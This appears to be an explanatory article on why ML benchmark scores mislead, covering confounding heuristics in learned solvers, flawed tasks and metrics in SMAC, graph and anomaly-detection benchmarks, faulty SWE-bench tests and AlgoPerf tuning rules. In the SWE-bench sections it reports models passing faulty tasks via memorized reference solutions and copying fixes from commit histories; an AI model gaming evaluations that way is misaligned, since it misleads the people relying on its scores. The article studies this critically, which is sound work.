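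But tuned settings don't always carry over to other problems, and a good heatmap can matter more when they don't. The researchers applied the settings tuned on evenly scattered cities to TSPLIB, a standard collection that includes many irregular layouts. On problems with 500 to 2,000 cities, the average excess was 2.4% with DIFUSCO, 10.1% with GT-Prior and 15.2% with Zero. On larger problems, GT-Prior had the lowest average excess at 3.5%, followed by Zero at 5.5% and DIFUSCO at 5.7%.

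Even the heatmaps depend on hand-designed steps. For 10,000 cities, DIFUSCO built a tour from its network's output, improved it with a conventional local search, and used the result to revise the heatmap. With this and some simpler cleaning, the final tours were 2.7% too long under default search settings, compared with 45.2% with the raw heatmap. On 1,000 cities, the raw heatmap did slightly better than the processed one, so the network had learned something useful at that size.

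### An early warning from architecture search

Researchers in image recognition had run into the same problem a few years earlier. Neural architecture search lets a program choose the design of a neural network, such as which operations to use and how to connect them. People still define the search space, which is the set of designs the program may choose from, and decide how to train the chosen network.

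Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, substituted random designs for searched ones. For each of eight search methods, they took eight designs the method had found and eight drawn at random from the same search space, and trained them all the same way. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, the largest gain over random designs was 0.69 percentage points. Across five datasets, the searched designs averaged lower than the random ones in 13 of 40 comparisons.

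Changes to training had a much larger effect. The team trained random designs from one popular search space on CIFAR-10, first with a basic procedure and then with all the tricks from recent papers. These included masking part of each image, applying automatically chosen distortions, training for 1,500 passes through the data instead of 600, and widening the network. Together, the tricks raised accuracy by over 3 points. The best of eight random designs trained this way reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

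Searching the popular search space could gain little, because most designs in it performed about equally well. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from this space and got accuracies from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Retraining a design with a different seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average. When the researchers replaced the available operations with a deliberately poor selection, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. Most of the performance seems to have come from the overall layout, which people had designed by hand.

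These results cover methods from 2019, mostly in one search space, and scores on CIFAR-10 were already close to their ceiling. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, one of the methods beat random designs by 2.9% in relative terms. Better search could therefore still help on harder tasks, but the small differences on CIFAR-10 were poor evidence of that.

### QMIX and its successors

QMIX is an algorithm for training a team of agents by reinforcement learning. Each agent learns to estimate the value of its own actions, and a mixing network combines these estimates into a value for the whole team:

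$$Q_{\text{tot}}=f(Q_1,\dots,Q_N),\qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0$$

The condition on the right, called the monotonicity constraint, means that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent can then choose its own best action without knowing what the others will do.

The constraint also makes some games impossible to represent. Suppose two agents earn 12 points if both hunt, lose 12 if only one does, and get nothing if neither does. Whether hunting is good for one agent depends on whether the other hunts, so QMIX may learn that neither should hunt. Several later algorithms relax the constraint, and their papers reported higher scores than QMIX's on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from a computer game.

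In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) noticed that the successors' programs differed from QMIX in other ways too. They first kept QMIX's algorithm but changed the optimizer, used rewards from several steps ahead, enlarged the network and extended the period of random exploration. Once they had tuned these choices for each battle, QMIX's win rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of the hardest battles and from 3% to 93% on another.

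They then searched the same kinds of settings for every algorithm and used two battles to choose one general configuration for each. Over nine difficult battles and a pursuit game, QMIX averaged 94.9%. Its successors Qatten, QPLEX and WQMIX averaged 92.7%, 92.5% and 90.5%, although Qatten has no result for the pursuit game. Value-Decomposition Networks (VDN), an older algorithm that adds up the agents' values, averaged 91.2%.

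This is good evidence that the successors' published advantage did not come from relaxing the constraint, but weaker evidence that QMIX is better than them. Each win rate is the median of five runs, and much of QMIX's lead comes from a single battle, where it won 75% of the time and the three successors won between 56% and 68%. On the other eight battles, QMIX averaged 96.8%, Qatten 96.5% and VDN 96.4%. All five algorithms won every time on three of those eight, so those three battles could not show any difference between them. The StarCraft benchmark also has other flaws.

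Hu and colleagues also tested the constraint more directly, by running each of two related algorithms with and without it. Both learned faster with the constraint. Since only one part changed in each comparison, this is better evidence about the constraint than the ranking of whole algorithms. The result applies to games in which the agents' interests rarely conflict, and the hunting game shows why it could differ elsewhere.

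### When the score falls without the network

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *FrontierCO*, found two clear cases in which the neural part did contribute. Their benchmark covers eight optimisation problems, with many test cases from competitions and public collections. They measured each solution's distance from the best known one, as a percentage that cannot exceed 100, and allowed up to an hour per case. For two systems, they also ran the underlying algorithm without its network:

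| Problem | Without the network | With the network | Best conventional solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 20.09% (2-opt) | 4.19% (DIFUSCO) | 0.03% (LKH-3) |
| Facility location | 6.50% (SCIP) | 3.22% (GCNN) | 0.00% (Gurobi) |

Both networks helped considerably, but both full systems were well behind the best conventional solver. Feng and colleagues conclude that networks can improve fairly weak heuristics, but that nobody yet knows whether they can improve strong ones.

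For the travelling salesman problem, the team removed the network without putting a simple rule in its place. This left only 2-opt, a local search that removes two connections at a time and rejoins the tour. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, a simple rule that builds a tour by inserting the farthest remaining city produced tours 11% to 12% too long, before any local search. The problems were different, but the comparison suggests that a better starting tour could provide some of DIFUSCO's 16-point advantage over 2-opt without a neural network.

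The facility location result is closer to a true substitution test. The task is to decide which warehouses to open and which customers each should serve. SCIP, a general solver, repeatedly splits the problem into smaller cases, and GCNN's network chooses where to split. Without the network, SCIP must use another rule, so the 3.3-point improvement probably comes from better splits.

The benefit did not show up on harder facility location problems, where GCNN and two other learned splitting methods all averaged exactly 55.35%, with the same standard deviation. Three separately trained networks are unlikely to make equally good choices, so SCIP probably spent the hour on earlier steps without the networks' choices ever affecting the answer.

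Something similar happened with the Steiner tree problem, where the goal is to connect certain points in a graph using edges with the lowest total weight. Feng and colleagues trained one neural network by reinforcement learning and another from solved examples, then used a conventional algorithm from 1980 to turn their predictions into solutions. On the hard cases, both averaged 13.10%. The team also found that a neural network trained on graphs of this type did not get better at predicting the right points, so the scores probably came entirely from the older algorithm.

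### Confounder or part of the method?

An add-on is a confounder when it differs between the systems being compared and researchers attribute the difference in scores to something else. The optimizer and the larger network in the QMIX study are clear examples, because they were unrelated to the monotonicity constraint and any of the algorithms could have used them. In such cases, researchers can give the add-on to every method and compare again.

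This remedy is not always fair. A heatmap is useless without a search that uses it, so scoring the network alone would miss what its developers built it for. It is fairer to compare the best system with the network to the best system without it, tuning the search separately for each. *Beyond the Heatmap* comes close to this by tuning the search for every heatmap, including the empty one.

Sometimes the heuristics added to a method are the real contribution. In the rewritten independent-set solver, two changes to how the search handles its list of partial solutions raised the number of SATLIB graphs solved from 2 to 211. These changes deserve separate credit, even though they involve no learning. In FrontierCO, language models wrote complete solvers, and one of these solvers beat KaMIS on the easier independent-set problems, with an average gap of 1.30% against 1.51%. That lead is small compared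 with how much the solver's results varied between graphs. The solver uses graph reduction and local search, the same techniques that made the neural network redundant in the 2018 solver. Here they are part of the method, because the claim is that a language model can choose and combine known heuristics well.

The intended benefit of a method matters too. Yang and colleagues ask whether a method with a more carefully hand-tuned search space is a better method for automatic design. Architecture search was meant to spare people hand-tuning, so an improvement that comes from more of it is not evidence that the method is better at automatic design. The hand-tuning is not a problem for someone who only wants an accurate image classifier.

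Learned solvers for optimisation problems are meant to remove the need to design new heuristics for every problem. An add-on built for one problem may not be available for the next. Böther and colleagues also tested a weighted version of the independent set problem, where the goal is to maximise the total weight of the chosen vertices. KaMIS needed different reduction rules for this version, and on some random graphs these ran out of time. The tree search with a pruned list found the best results on those graphs. On a set of graphs from Amazon, KaMIS could not run because the weights were too large, and the tree search ran out of memory. Only Gurobi, a general commercial solver, could handle them.

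## What if the benchmark's own assumptions are wrong?

If a benchmark's assumptions are wrong, it can have low construct validity, meaning that it ranks methods by something other than the ability it is said to measure. Adding test items or tuning every method fairly doesn't fix this, because it only makes the measurement of that other thing more precise. Researchers have found benchmarks where the task did not require the ability, the scoring rule did not reward it, or the answer key was wrong.

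A little arithmetic shows why such flaws can both compress scores and reorder methods. Suppose that only a share *u* of the test items depends on the ability in question. On those items, methods A and B score *a*<sub>A</sub> and *a*<sub>B</sub>. On the others, where something else decides the result, they score *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. Then

$$\text{A's lead}=u\,(a_A-a_B)+(1-u)\,(c_A-c_B)$$

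If A is 20 points better at the ability but only 30% of the items require it, the first term is 6 points. If the two do equally well on the other items, A leads by 6 points instead of 20. If B does 10 points better on them, the second term is −7 and B leads by 1 point.

### Winning battles without looking

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, on which QMIX and its successors competed, is supposed to test whether agents can cooperate when each controls one unit and sees only the part of the battlefield visible to that unit. In all 14 scenarios, the agents play against the game's built-in opponent.

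In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents needed to see the battle at all. They trained policies (rules for choosing actions) that received only the agent's identity and the current time step. The training algorithm could still use the state of the whole battlefield, as is usual on this benchmark, but the finished policies could not. Such an "open-loop" policy can do little more than replay a learned sequence of moves. If a battle always starts the same way and involves no chance, some fixed sequence is as good as any strategy that reacts to events, but if chance matters much, a fixed sequence should fail.

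The open-loop policies did worse overall, but they won far more often than players who cannot see the enemy should. When trained with MAPPO, a widely used algorithm, they matched ordinary policies on at least four scenarios. On two others they fell well short but still had high win rates. The team then used another algorithm, QMIX, to train open-loop policies on the scenarios that the MAPPO versions had not fully solved. One of these did well on a scenario where the MAPPO version had learned nothing. Only four scenarios had no successful open-loop policy from either algorithm.

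In a second experiment, the team tried to use the time step alone to predict ordinary QMIX policies' estimates of future reward. For most of a battle, the typical error was only 5% to 10% of the average estimate. This is weaker evidence than the win rates, because a small difference between the estimates for two actions can decide which one an agent takes.

The original scenarios are not trivial, because agents may need a lot of exploration to find a winning sequence of actions, such as all attacking one enemy until it dies and then moving on to the next. But an algorithm that is good at finding such sequences may still react poorly to surprises. If two algorithms both find the sequence, both will win nearly every time, even if one reacts much better than the other. Where the sequence is hard to find, an algorithm can beat one that reacts better simply by exploring well.

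SMACv2, the team's replacement, requires agents to react. Each battle has randomly chosen teams, drawn from three types of unit, and random starting positions, so an agent cannot know beforehand what unit it will control or where it will start. The two sides start either as mirror images of each other or with the enemies surrounding the allies. SMACv2 also uses the game's own sight and attack ranges for each type of unit (with a minimum attack range), whereas the original benchmark gave every type the same ranges. The open-loop policy failed on every SMACv2 map, even those where QMIX and MAPPO won often.

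The new maps may also separate algorithms better. QPLEX averaged only 2.4 points less than QMIX in the previous section's retuned comparison, but it did clearly worse on several SMACv2 maps, especially those with 20 units on each side. With three seeds per algorithm, this is only suggestive. However, scores near zero separate algorithms as badly as scores near 100%, and every algorithm had a very low win rate on SMACv2 maps with 20 allies against 23 enemies.

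Random battles alone don't test cooperation with limited sight, because units can see farther than they can shoot, so an agent usually sees every enemy it could attack. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps when every agent could see the enemies in its range, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when only the first agent to spot an enemy could see it. The two conditions differed only in what agents could see, so hidden information matters here.

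At first, though, the two conditions had produced similar results. The software gave each agent a list of the actions it could currently take, which revealed the enemies within its range. The gap became clear only after the team removed that list and gave the allies one more unit than the enemy.

### Graph learning without the graph

In graph learning, a network that never receives the links between items is the counterpart of a policy that cannot see. These plain networks often beat every graph method on the Cornell dataset, and this happens on other datasets too.

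Katsman, Lou and Gilbert (2024), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks*, carefully tuned a plain network on seven of the most common datasets. In one, Amazon Computers, the task is to classify products, and the links join products that customers buy together. An earlier paper had reported 44.9% accuracy for a plain network and 82.6% for GCN, a standard graph method, so the links seemed to add almost 40 points. The tuned plain network also scored 82.6%.

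Results on Coauthor Physics, a graph of researchers, show both bunched scores and a changed ranking. GCN, two other graph methods and two versions of a fourth had published scores between 92.5% and 93.0%. The plain network scored 94.8%, higher than all of these and all but one of the other graph methods compared. If links add so little, methods that differ in how they use links will tie, and their order will depend on how well each handles the items' own features.

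Katsman and colleagues conclude that the graph helps little on five of the seven datasets. That may be too strong, because they tuned only the plain network and took the other scores from earlier papers, which may have used different amounts of training data. On PubMed, a citation network, the published graph scores fall into two groups, one from 78% to 81% and the other at about 88% and 91%. The plain network scored 86.8%, which is between the two groups.

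In a more careful comparison, they tuned both GCN and the plain network on the same data. On Amazon Computers, the plain network trailed GCN by more than 30 points with only 100 of the 767 features, but by less than 6 points with all of them. On Cora, another citation network, the gap stayed between 15 and 20 points with any number of features above 600.

The researchers' explanation is that the features of Amazon Computers leak the graph, meaning they contain much of the same information as the links. Alternatively, the features may describe the products well enough to make the links unnecessary. Either way, graph methods can improve the score by only a few points. The links still have some value, because closing a 6-point gap would remove about a third of the plain network's errors.

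Taking away the links also takes away a computation, because a graph network uses links to pass information between connected items. If the score drops, the cause could be the missing computation and not the missing facts. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separated the two by adding a third condition, much like the substitution tests in the previous section. They trained three kinds of graph network to predict properties of molecules, using either the real chemical bonds or a Cayley graph, a regular pattern of links that has nothing to do with the molecule. They also trained a network with no links. The scores below are averages over the three kinds of graph network, on a scale where guessing gets 50 and a perfect ranking of the molecules gets 100:

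| Dataset | No links | Unrelated links | Real bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOLHIV (activity against HIV) | 63.8 | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| MOLBBBP (passage from blood to brain) | 64.9 | 60.1 | 65.8 |
| MOLBACE (blocking an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease) | 51.8 | 58.9 | 56.6 |

On MOLHIV, adding links raised the score by more than 4 points, but unrelated links worked as well as real chemical bonds. A researcher who compared only the network without links to the one with real bonds would have credited the bonds with an improvement that seems to come from the extra computation. On MOLBBBP, real bonds did much better than unrelated links, so they carry useful information, but the network without links scored within a point of the one with real bonds. The MOLBACE results are too noisy to rank, with standard deviations of up to 12 points over three runs.

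Bechler-Speicher and colleagues count five of nine comparisons in which the unrelated graph matched or beat the real one, although in two of the five the real graph was slightly ahead but within the noise. The evidence that MOLHIV does not require the real bonds is fairly good. Molecular graphs can still be useful on other datasets, since two of the three networks clearly needed them on MOLBBBP.

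A benchmark can require the graph and still be a poor way to compare graph methods. Katsman and colleagues built an artificial dataset whose features are pure noise and tested how well models could predict which items are linked. The plain network scored 49.1 and GCN 54.7, where guessing scores 50. The graph was necessary, but even GCN barely used it. They also recommend three real social networks, on which GCN scored from 82.8 to 90.6 at predicting links and the plain network from 50.3 to 60.1. We would expect links to help predict other links. Because GCN was the only graph method tested, these results don't show whether the datasets can separate two good graph methods.

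### How a random detector scored 0.96

Even if a task requires the right ability, the scoring rule may reward something else. This happened for years in time-series anomaly detection, which looks for faults in streams of measurements such as the pressures and flows in a water network. A detector gives every time point a suspicion score and flags the points above a threshold. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged points that lie within a fault. Recall, *R*, is the share of the faults' points that the detector flags. The usual score combines the two:

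$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This score can be too strict. An engineer needs one alarm per fault and doesn't care whether the detector flags all 100 minutes of it. Many papers therefore used point adjustment, in which the scoring program counts every point of a fault as found if the detector flags any of them. The program still counts false alarms point by point.

Suppose a pump runs for 1,000 minutes and has a fault for 100 of them. A useful detector flags the last 50 minutes of the fault and raises 20 false alarms. A random detector flags 2% of all minutes, typically 2 during the fault and 18 outside it.

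| | Useful detector | Random detector |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes flagged within the fault | 50 | 2 |
| False alarms | 20 | 18 |
| Ordinary F1 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| F1 with point adjustment | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Point adjustment turns the random detector's 2 lucky minutes into 100. The gap between the detectors almost disappears, and what remains of it points the wrong way. Nor does the random detector need much luck. If it flags a share *f* of all points, its chance of hitting a fault of *L* points at least once is

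$$1-(1-f)^L$$

which is 87% here and rises quickly for longer faults.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, tested a random detector on real data. These are its scores on three datasets from water systems, next to those of UAE, the best detector overall in the study:

| Dataset | Random, ordinary F1 | UAE, ordinary F1 | Random, adjusted F1 | UAE, adjusted F1 |
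|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADI | 0.109 | 0.354 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| SWaT | 0.089 | 0.453 | 0.917 | 0.869 |
| SKAB | 0.537 | 0.538 | 0.986 | 0.970 |

The random detector reached 0.961 on WADI by flagging only 0.17% of the time points. WADI has one reading per second, so its longest fault, at 29 minutes, contains 1,740 points, and the chance of flagging at least one of them is about 95%. Flagging 0.17% of the points outside the faults produces only about 280 false alarms, compared with nearly 10,000 points within faults, most of which the scoring program counted as found. The random detector also benefited from a threshold chosen using the test labels, but so did UAE.

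Point adjustment did not always reverse the order. On data from computer servers, UAE still scored higher than the random detector, with 0.972 against 0.759. SKAB has another problem, which changing the adjustment cannot fix. Faults make up 36.7% of its points, so a detector that flags every point has a precision of 0.367, a recall of 1 and an ordinary F1 of 0.537. UAE's ordinary F1 on SKAB is no better than that.

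Garg and colleagues proposed a composite score that calculates recall from the number of faults detected and precision from individual points. In the pump example, the useful detector scores 0.83 and the random one 0.18. On WADI, UAE scores 0.53 and the random detector 0.13. A single alarm during a fault still counts as a detection, but it no longer offsets hundreds of false alarms.

### Testing the replacements for point adjustment

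Other researchers also proposed replacement metrics, and most of the evidence that these were robust came from their inventors. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, July 2026) tested metrics independently on 250 series from the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with one anomaly, and on smaller sets of series from five other benchmarks. Lyu used each metric to score six real detectors and a group of uninformative ones, including random detectors. A metric failed on a series if an uninformative detector reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score.

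Three groups of metrics behaved differently. Affiliation F1 rewards alarms for being close to the anomaly in time. ROC metrics are based on how often an anomalous point gets a higher suspicion score than a normal one. Precision-recall (PR) metrics are based on how many of the flagged points are anomalous. Lyu also tested PA%K, a stricter form of point adjustment that gives full credit for an anomaly only if the detector flags at least K% of it. The table shows the share of the 250 series on which each metric failed:

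| Metric | One random attempt | Best of 10 attempts | Best of 41 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| ROC metrics | 4–5% | 25–27% | 60–64% |
| PA%K | 1–2% | 4–8% | 7–14% |
| Two main PR metrics | 2% | 5% | 8% |

With one attempt, none of the replacement metrics failed on as many as 25% of the series, the level at which Lyu calls a metric "gameable". The same was true on the other benchmarks. The replacements therefore fixed the original problem for researchers who run a detector once and report the result. But affiliation F1 passed 25% with the best of 3 attempts, and the ROC metrics passed it with the best of 9 to 11.

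The difference comes from how much a random detector's score can vary. Under an ROC metric, guessing averages about 0.5, but with only one anomaly per series, a single guess's score varies widely, and the best of many guesses can be excellent. Under a PR metric, a random detector can hardly do better than the share of anomalous points, typically 0.34% in this archive, so every guess scores close to zero. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success on every series, the best of 41 attempts would succeed on 56% of the series. The PR metrics failed on only 8%, so extra attempts helped the random detectors very little.

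On affiliation F1, a single random attempt typically scores 0.68, which leaves real detectors only about the top third of the scale to differ in. The metric also barely penalizes large timing errors. A detector whose alarms were off by four times the length of a typical anomaly still scored almost as well as the best real detector.

Lyu picked the best attempt separately for each series, which makes the problem look worse than it would be for most published results. A researcher who picks one seed for a whole benchmark gains less, because a seed's luck varies from series to series. The results also varied between benchmarks. On the server data, where the real detectors were strong, even the best of 41 attempts rarely came close to them. On a benchmark called NAB, the recommended PR metric, VUS-PR, failed on 25% of the series. Lyu did not test WADI or SWaT.

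The choice of metric still affects which detector wins. The replacement metrics mostly agreed about the overall order of the six real detectors, but they disagreed about the best one on 84% of the series. The metrics that held up best disagreed with one another on 63%. Lyu treats these percentages as rough because they rest on only six detectors. But a paper that reports the winner under one metric may well have found a different winner under another.

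### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified grades each solution with hidden tests, since software engineering benchmarks usually have no written answer key. Its 500 tasks come from real changes to Python projects, and a model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the change. Some tests check that the solution fixes the problem, and others check that everything else still works. The projects' developers wrote these tests to check one particular solution, so other solutions that are just as good can fail them.

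OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The audit found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In about 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow, because they required details that a correct solution need not have. One task is to improve the diagrams produced by the tool pylint. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the task description, so a solution that uses any other name fails. In about 26 tasks, the tests were too wide. For example, a change to the mathematics library sympy had fixed three problems. Only one of them is in the task description, but the tests check all three. The remaining seven or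 so tasks had other faults.

If no model could pass those 82 tasks, even a perfect programmer would score only 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, only 2.7 points lower, so part of the bunching at the top of this ranking is probably due to saturation.

The ceiling is not firm, however. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not specify. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that parameter and roughly which version of the Django software had introduced it, so it had probably learned about the change in training. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks. All three could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

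Faulty tests and memorized solutions can together reverse a ranking. Suppose one model solves all 418 sound tasks and none of the 82 faulty ones, for a score of 83.6%. Another fails 20 of the sound tasks but passes 31 of the faulty ones by reproducing memorized solutions. It scores 85.8% and ranks first, although it is worse at programming.

Estimates of the error rate have varied a lot. Epoch AI was once confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks (25 to 50) had problems, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's count could be too low for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests are unlikely to be too strict, but some could be too easy to pass.

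### Scores above the apparent ceiling

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each of these by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

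The audit found four main kinds of fault. Good solutions can fail because tests require details that the instructions don't mention, because instructions leave out requirements that nobody could reasonably guess, or because instructions point towards the wrong behaviour. Incomplete solutions can pass because tests check too little of the requested feature. The engineers gave this last fault as the most common for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%.

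Although 30% of the tasks are faulty, the ceiling is higher than 70%, because tasks with weak tests do not lower it. If we include only the faults that should make correct solutions fail, the ceiling is about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents'. The best model had already scored 80.3%, up from a top score of 23.3% eight months earlier, so it must have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with such faults. It may have guessed or already known what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

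Tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak both push scores together. Suppose two models can solve 80% and 60% of tasks. If the tests for 24% of tasks reject every solution and the tests for another 6% accept every solution, the models score 62% and 48%, and their gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. By the same reasoning, the 4.9 points that separated six leading models on SWE-Bench Pro under a common harness could correspond to about 7 points on sound tasks, assuming the faults affect every model equally. But a model that has seen the original solutions has an advantage on tasks with strict tests, and a careless model benefits most from weak ones, so the faults could also change the models' ranking.

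### Code that passes but would not be merged

Even sound tests can check less than a user needs. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether the people who maintain software projects would accept solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. METR did not tell them whether each change came from a model or a person.

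Maintainers differ in their standards, so METR gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models' scores averaged 24 points below their test scores, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the average difference was 35 points. Some rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

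METR warns against reading this as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the remaining problems. The reviewers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share may be quite different for the models of late 2026.

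The maintainers' decisions also changed the order of the models. METR estimated how long a task could be, in terms of the time a human would need, before each model's chance of success fell to 50%:

| Model | Judged by the tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
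| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last. METR found that its code quality, which the tests do not measure, was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. These estimates are very rough, because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond it. The differences of a few minutes in the last column could easily be noise, but GPT-5's drop is large enough to suggest that the tests measured something different from what the maintainers judged. Someone who only wants a working fix may be right to prefer the order in the first column.

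One of METR's side results seems to contradict OpenAI's first audit. The maintainers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one task. The sample was small and not random, and it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, which is still far below the 59.4% that OpenAI found among often-failed tasks.

But the two studies measured different things. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests or description were faulty, whereas METR's maintainers judged whether a failed solution was good enough to merge. When a weak model fails an unfair test, its code may have been wrong anyway. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining failures comes from the tests. A model that solves half of SWE-bench Verified fails 250 tasks, and the 82 faulty ones can account for at most a third of those failures. The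 two models that tied for first in the ranking scored 79.2%, so each failed only 104 tasks, and the same 82 could account for almost four-fifths of those.

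## Which evaluation practices reduce the problem?

Fair tuning rules, larger tests and crude baselines each remove only one cause of misleading scores. Tuning is the hardest to control, because a developer's past experience with a method affects the results as much as the tuning trials reported in a paper. The AlgoPerf benchmark tries to solve this by requiring competitors to include the tuning in their submissions.

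### A benchmark with rules for tuning

AlgoPerf compares training algorithms, each made up of an optimizer, its settings and how those settings change during training. Its nine workloads include translation, speech recognition and predicting clicks on advertisements. Each workload fixes the data, the model, a target score on validation data and a time limit. Every algorithm runs on the same four graphics processors (GPUs) and is judged by how quickly it reaches the target. Submitters can't change the model, so they can't credit an optimizer with a gain that came from a better network.

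The benchmark has two sets of rules. Under external tuning, submitters state in advance a range of settings, which must be the same for all workloads. The organisers then try several settings from that range on each workload and count the best result. Under self-tuning, the algorithm must use one configuration for every workload or adjust its own settings as it trains. Any time it spends searching counts towards the time limit, which is 1.5 times as long to allow for this. Under both sets of rules, inventors who know where their method works best have to write that knowledge into the submission, where others can see it.

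To combine the workloads, let *r* be an algorithm's time on one workload divided by the fastest time that any submission achieved there. The score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{\text{workloads}}\max\left(0,\ \frac{4-r}{3}\right)$$

and a workload adds nothing if the algorithm misses the target. The fastest algorithm on a workload earns the full ninth of a point, one that takes 2.5 times as long earns half of that, and one that takes four times as long earns nothing.

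### What the 2026 round found

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 submissions under the self-tuning rules. Schedule-Free AdamW came first with a score of 0.568 and reached six of the nine targets. It averages the model's weights during training, so developers don't need to plan how the learning rate should fall.

A submission called AdEMAMix came second with a score of 0.519. This optimizer adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW and phases it in during a warm-up period. But the submission set the warm-up to 500,000 steps, and the workloads last between about 8,000 and 113,000, so the second average hardly took effect and the optimizer was essentially a well-tuned AdamW. Another submission, in which the slower average did take effect, finished twelfth with 0.246. A reader who saw only the leaderboard could easily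 have credited AdEMAMix's new idea with second place.

A single workload can also change which algorithm ranks first. Each workload can add up to 0.111 to a score, more than twice the 0.049 gap between first and second. By the formula above, leaving out DeepSpeech, one of the two speech workloads, would put the disguised AdamW ahead by about 0.58 to 0.52. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warns more generally that the choice of tasks can favour one class of models over another, and that averaging can pull a method far down the ranking if it does badly on a single task.

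Rankings also depend on how strict the targets are. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier, the real AdEMAMix rose from twelfth place to second and the disguised AdamW fell from second to seventh. Both sets of targets hid differences between submissions, so neither ranking is the correct one. A strict target gives no credit for a near miss, and no submission reached the original ResNet-50 target, so that workload did not separate them. The easier targets made the advertising workload almost useless, because 12 of the 13 submissions finished it in 3% of the time allowed.

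How an algorithm is implemented also affects its score. The winning entry was written in PyTorch, a software library for training models. The same algorithm written in JAX, another such library, came fifth and reached a different set of targets. Muon's two entries scored 0.285 in JAX and 0.423 in PyTorch, and the team traced the difference by changing one thing at a time. Moving to PyTorch added 0.012, dividing Muon's matrix calculations among the GPUs added 0.017, and switching to the second entry's hyperparameters added 0.109, nearly four-fifths of the total. But the measured effect of a change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Removing the division of work from the finished version lowered the score by 0.040, more than twice what adding it had gained.

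### One setting for nine workloads

Kasimbeg and colleagues also measured how much each optimizer depends on its settings. They tried 100 configurations of four optimizers on all nine workloads and divided the time limit by the time needed to reach the target, so a value of 2 means finishing in half the time. For runs that missed the target, they projected the learning curve forward, and they counted a zero if it would have taken more than twice the limit. The table gives averages over the workloads:

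| Optimizer | Best single configuration | Best configuration for each workload | Share kept | Configurations averaging 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW (a variant of AdamW) | 0.99 | 1.51 | 65.5% | 70% |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 | 47.0% | 71% |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 | 61.4% | 1% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 | 41.5% | 85% |

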